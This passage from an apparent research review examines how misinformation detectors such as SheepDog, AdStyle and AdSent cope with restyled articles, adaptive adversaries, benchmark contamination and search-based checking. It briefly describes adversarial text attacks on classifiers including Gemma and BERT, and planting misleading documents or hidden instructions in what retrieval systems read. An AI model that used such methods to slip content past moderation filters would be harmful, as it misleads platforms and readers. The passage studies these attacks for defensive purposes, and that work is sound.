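SheepDog's four tones stay the same throughout training, so a detector can learn to handle those and little else. AdStyle, a training method by Park and colleagues, repeatedly searches for rewriting instructions that the current detector handles badly. In each of ten rounds, GPT-3.5 receives earlier instructions, each with a score for how much it confused the detector, and proposes 30 new ones. The researchers try these on 30 training articles and keep three that confuse the detector, preserve the articles' meaning and differ from one another. They then rewrite the whole training set with those three and continue training.

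An instruction counts as most confusing when it brings the detector's AUC close to 0.5, the level expected by chance. The method avoids instructions that push the AUC far below 0.5, because a complete reversal may mean that the rewriting has damaged the content.

The next table gives AUC on rewritten test articles, averaged over four publishers' styles. GPT-3.5 rewrote the test articles except in the last row.

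| Test | Ordinary detector | SheepDog | AdStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 0.855 | 0.901 | 0.940 |
| PolitiFact, 10% of training data | 0.611 | 0.653 | 0.783 |
| GossipCop | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| GossipCop, 10% of training data | 0.692 | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| COVID-19 posts | 0.874 | 0.963 | 0.972 |
| PolitiFact, rewritten by Gemini-Pro | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.912 |

AdStyle's lead over SheepDog is largest with few training articles and almost disappears on the full GossipCop dataset. Its lead over the ordinary detector is nearly the same on Gemini-Pro's rewrites as on GPT-3.5's, which is good evidence that what it learned isn't specific to one rewriter.

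AdStyle has no consistency loss and uses ordinary labels for the rewritten articles. Its good results suggest that varied training text matters more than the consistency loss, but AdStyle also used far more rewrites, up to 30 per article compared with SheepDog's two. Careful selection contributed little, since the average AUC on PolitiFact was still 0.930 when Park and colleagues chose three of the 30 proposals at random. The average fell to 0.883 when they withheld the earlier scores from GPT-3.5. The scores apparently led GPT-3.5 to make unusual requests, such as a "cryptic and enigmatic tone", which produced sentences that were much less predictable to the detector's underlying language model than SheepDog's training rewrites.

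*MANTIS* uses a similar idea with a fixed set of attributes, giving more weight during training to the most damaging kind of rewrite. Its detector scored between 90 and 93 on PolitiFact articles with altered style, emotion or framing, and two to three points lower without this weighting. It also beat SheepDog's published scores on all four publisher sets, none of which were used in its training. It beat AdSent on sets C and D but not on A and B. With only 90 test articles, differences of two or three points are too small to establish which method is better.

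### Transfer to other attributes

When Guo and colleagues made the articles happier, SheepDog's accuracy barely changed on GossipCop but fell sharply on PolitiFact. Training on "emotionally triggering" rewrites evidently did not make it robust to every change of emotion.

The most surprising failure is SheepDog's score of 39.63 on neutralised GossipCop articles, where it labelled nearly every article fake. SheepDog's training includes rewrites in a "neutral" or "objective" tone and a loss that rewards treating them like the originals, so this should have been one of its easiest tests. Perhaps the new rewriter's neutral prose differs from GPT-3.5's, or something went wrong in the experiment. The result needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as a general weakness of training on styles.

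### Transfer to other datasets

A different dataset is a harder test because its topics, publishers and label meanings may all differ. Tahmasebi and colleagues trained SheepDog on PolitiFact and tested it on LUN. Other teams' results on the original LUN articles provide a comparison for its score.

| Detector | Training data | Accuracy on LUN |
|---|---|---|
| SheepDog | LUN | 93% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | None | 87% |
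| GPT-3.5 | None | 81% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 72% |
| SheepDog | PolitiFact | 67% |

SheepDog's robustness to style did not make it a good detector on a different dataset. When trained on PolitiFact and tested on LUN, it did worse than three models with no training for the task. PolitiFact's small training set of 360 articles probably contributed. Neutralising the LUN articles lowered its accuracy further, to 61%.

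Tahmasebi and colleagues report that AdSent did better than SheepDog on both versions of LUN and that its scores fell less after neutralisation. They credit both its training and its base model, but the base model alone may explain the higher scores. When Singh and colleagues tested LLaMA-3-8B, a close relative of that base model, it reached 87% without fine-tuning. Comparing AdSent with the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on ordinary PolitiFact articles would test whether its training helps.

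The theorem on invariant detectors doesn't guarantee success here either, because it covers settings that differ only in how the attribute and the label became associated. PolitiFact and LUN also differ in how articles are labeled, since PolitiFact uses fact-checkers' verdicts and LUN uses the publisher's identity.

Sikosana (2026), in *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?*, compared nine detectors on two collections of COVID-19 texts. Sikosana calls the study a cross-corpus benchmark, but trained and tested the detectors within each collection and acknowledges that the study does not attempt full transfer. The results are still useful for judging the benchmarks. On COVID19-FNIR, whose true and false texts come from different kinds of source, a linear classifier based on word and character frequencies had a macro-F1 of 0.997, and an average of five neural networks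 had 0.996. On the other collection, CONSTRAINT, the linear classifier had 0.957 and the networks' average was 0.927.

AdStyle's evaluation also takes its COVID-19 posts from CONSTRAINT. If word frequencies are nearly enough to separate the dataset's two classes, a high score after restyling may mean that the rewriter kept the words that distinguish them. Sikosana also found that the best single network on COVID19-FNIR was second to last on CONSTRAINT. But the networks' scores on COVID19-FNIR differ by less than the variation between training runs, so this reversal is weak evidence about the networks themselves.

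### Training on edits that change the label

SheepDog and AdStyle train a detector on rewritten articles that keep their original labels, which teaches it to ignore the features that the rewriting changed. *Counterfactually augmented data* is meant to teach a model which features should affect its decision. Annotators edit a text just enough to change its correct label, and the developer trains the model on both versions.

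The results have been mixed. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) added altered sentence pairs to the training data for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The augmented data gave no better generalisation than the same amount of ordinary data, and sometimes made models less robust on difficult examples.

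Joshi and He (2022) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The features that annotators edit are useful, but training on them can keep a model from learning other useful features that nobody edited. It can also strengthen misleading correlations already in the data. Joshi and He conclude that a lack of variety in the edits limits the method. Nie and colleagues' earlier experiment fits this explanation, since training on swapped subjects and objects nearly solved that problem but hardly helped with misplaced adjectives.

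A further difficulty is that the input to a text-only misinformation detector, unlike the input in the sentence-pair task, may not contain everything needed to find the right answer. Nothing in the Millhaven library item shows whether the library reopened or stayed shut, so training on both versions could teach the detector a fact about one library, or a preference for one verb, but not how to check such a claim.

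Training on restyled articles could also make a detector less sensitive to edits that change whether an article is true. Tramèr and colleagues observed this kind of side effect in image classifiers. The published evaluations of SheepDog, AdSent and AdStyle mostly test rewrites meant to keep the label, so they don't show whether these detectors became less sensitive in this way.

### An adversary who adapts

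A test designer normally finalises the altered test set before running the detector, but someone trying to get a false story past a filter may be able to see whether it was blocked and try again. To measure this risk, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, built BODEGA, a benchmark that covers the detection of hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. A simulated attacker makes small changes to a text and can use the classifier's responses to choose among them. The attack gains points for changing the classifier's answer and loses points for changing the text's meaning or spelling.

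The most successful method changed the classifiers' answers on about 90% of the news articles. Rumours were the hardest to attack, but the best methods still succeeded about 60% of the time. Larger models were often more vulnerable. Attacks on Gemma, with 2 or 7 billion parameters, were up to 27% more successful than those on BERT. Gemma still scored better than BERT on unaltered texts in six of eight comparisons, so accuracy on unaltered texts doesn't reliably indicate resistance to attacks.

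These figures aren't comparable with the drops on style sets, because BODEGA mostly changes single words or characters and uses an automatic measure to check whether the meaning survived. The classifiers also had no special training for robustness. But the results do show that testing on a fixed set overestimates how well a detector works against someone who can learn from its answers.

AdStyle's training comes closest to anticipating an adversary who adapts to the detector, because its rewrites change as the detector improves. Park and colleagues also tested AdStyle against an adversarially trained paraphrasing program, and its AUC was 0.921, compared with 0.831 for the ordinary detector. An adversary who could learn from AdStyle's outputs might do more damage. AdSent has a similar problem, because its protection depends on a neutraliser that an adversary could also study.

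### Articles a language model may have seen

FakeNewsNet has been public since 2018, so a recent language model may have been trained on its articles or on the fact-checks behind their labels. This could make the model look either less or more robust than it is. If it recognises the original article but not the rewritten one, its score falls, and the fall looks like dependence on style. If it recognises the story in any version from the names and events, it looks robust, but that recognition won't help it classify news published after its training.

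In *TripleFact*, Xu and Yan (2025) studied the effect by deliberately fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on material from their own tests, in some cases with the answers included. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.85 on recent claims from social media, and from 0.40 to 0.52 on newly written headlines and stories. The abstract describes the first increase as an inflation of "up to 23%" in conventional evaluations. The increase is better read as showing what deliberate leakage can do, because it doesn't measure how much existing benchmarks have leaked into existing models.

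Xu and Yan combine three tests into one score, which stayed between 0.49 and 0.57 despite the contamination. The separate tests were affected by it, but the combined score stayed level because a penalty for relying on familiar names grew as the other two scores rose. To calculate the penalty, they replace real people and organisations in older claims with invented ones and check whether accuracy falls. Of the 17 models compared, Llama-3-70B had the largest fall in accuracy, at ten percentage points, and most models changed by less than four. But every model was right on less than 35% of the renamed claims, which leaves little room for a fall to show.

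A designer can avoid most of this problem by rewriting articles published after the model's training data ends. That isn't possible for SheepDog's four style sets, which consist entirely of old articles.

### Detectors that look for evidence

Xu and Yan also provide the best recent figures on fresh claims for detectors that search for evidence. For a week, they turned posts on trending topics into claims and gave each model the top ten search results. They then compared the models' answers with fact-checkers' verdicts published days later. OpenAI's o1-preview was right 88% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 80% and GPT-4o 74%.

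Memorisation can't explain these scores, since the claims were new. But Xu and Yan didn't test the same claims without search results, so the benefit of searching is unknown. They didn't restyle the claims either, so the test provides no evidence on robustness to style. Claims that fact-checkers settle within days may also be easier to check than most.

Searching also introduces weaknesses. According to the survey by Wei and colleagues, adversaries can plant misleading documents where a system will find them, or hide instructions in the text it reads. A reworded claim can lead the search to different evidence. Systems that take many steps may carry an early mistake through to the verdict. A test designer should therefore restyle the claim, record which documents the system retrieves for each version, and check whether the search or the final judgement caused any change in the verdict.

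### Current models and deployed systems

No one seems to have published a test of the strongest models of late 2026 on sets A to D or the sentiment sets. Singh and colleagues published their work in November 2026, but the three models they used date from 2023 and 2024. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *MANTIS* and Lai's small test on celebrity stories, but neither shows how training on altered articles would affect a current model.

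There also seems to be no published evidence that training on altered articles has reduced evasion in a deployed system. Przybyła and colleagues note that large platforms commonly use text classifiers for moderation, either to filter content before human review or to act automatically. Wei and colleagues list deploying auditable systems with human reviewers as one of the field's open challenges.

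Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for testing on an actual news feed, partly because half of the benchmark articles are fake. On the original PolitiFact articles, AdSent caught 38 of 45 fakes and wrongly flagged 2 of 45 real articles. If it kept those rates on a news feed where one article in 20 was fake, half of the articles it flagged would be real.
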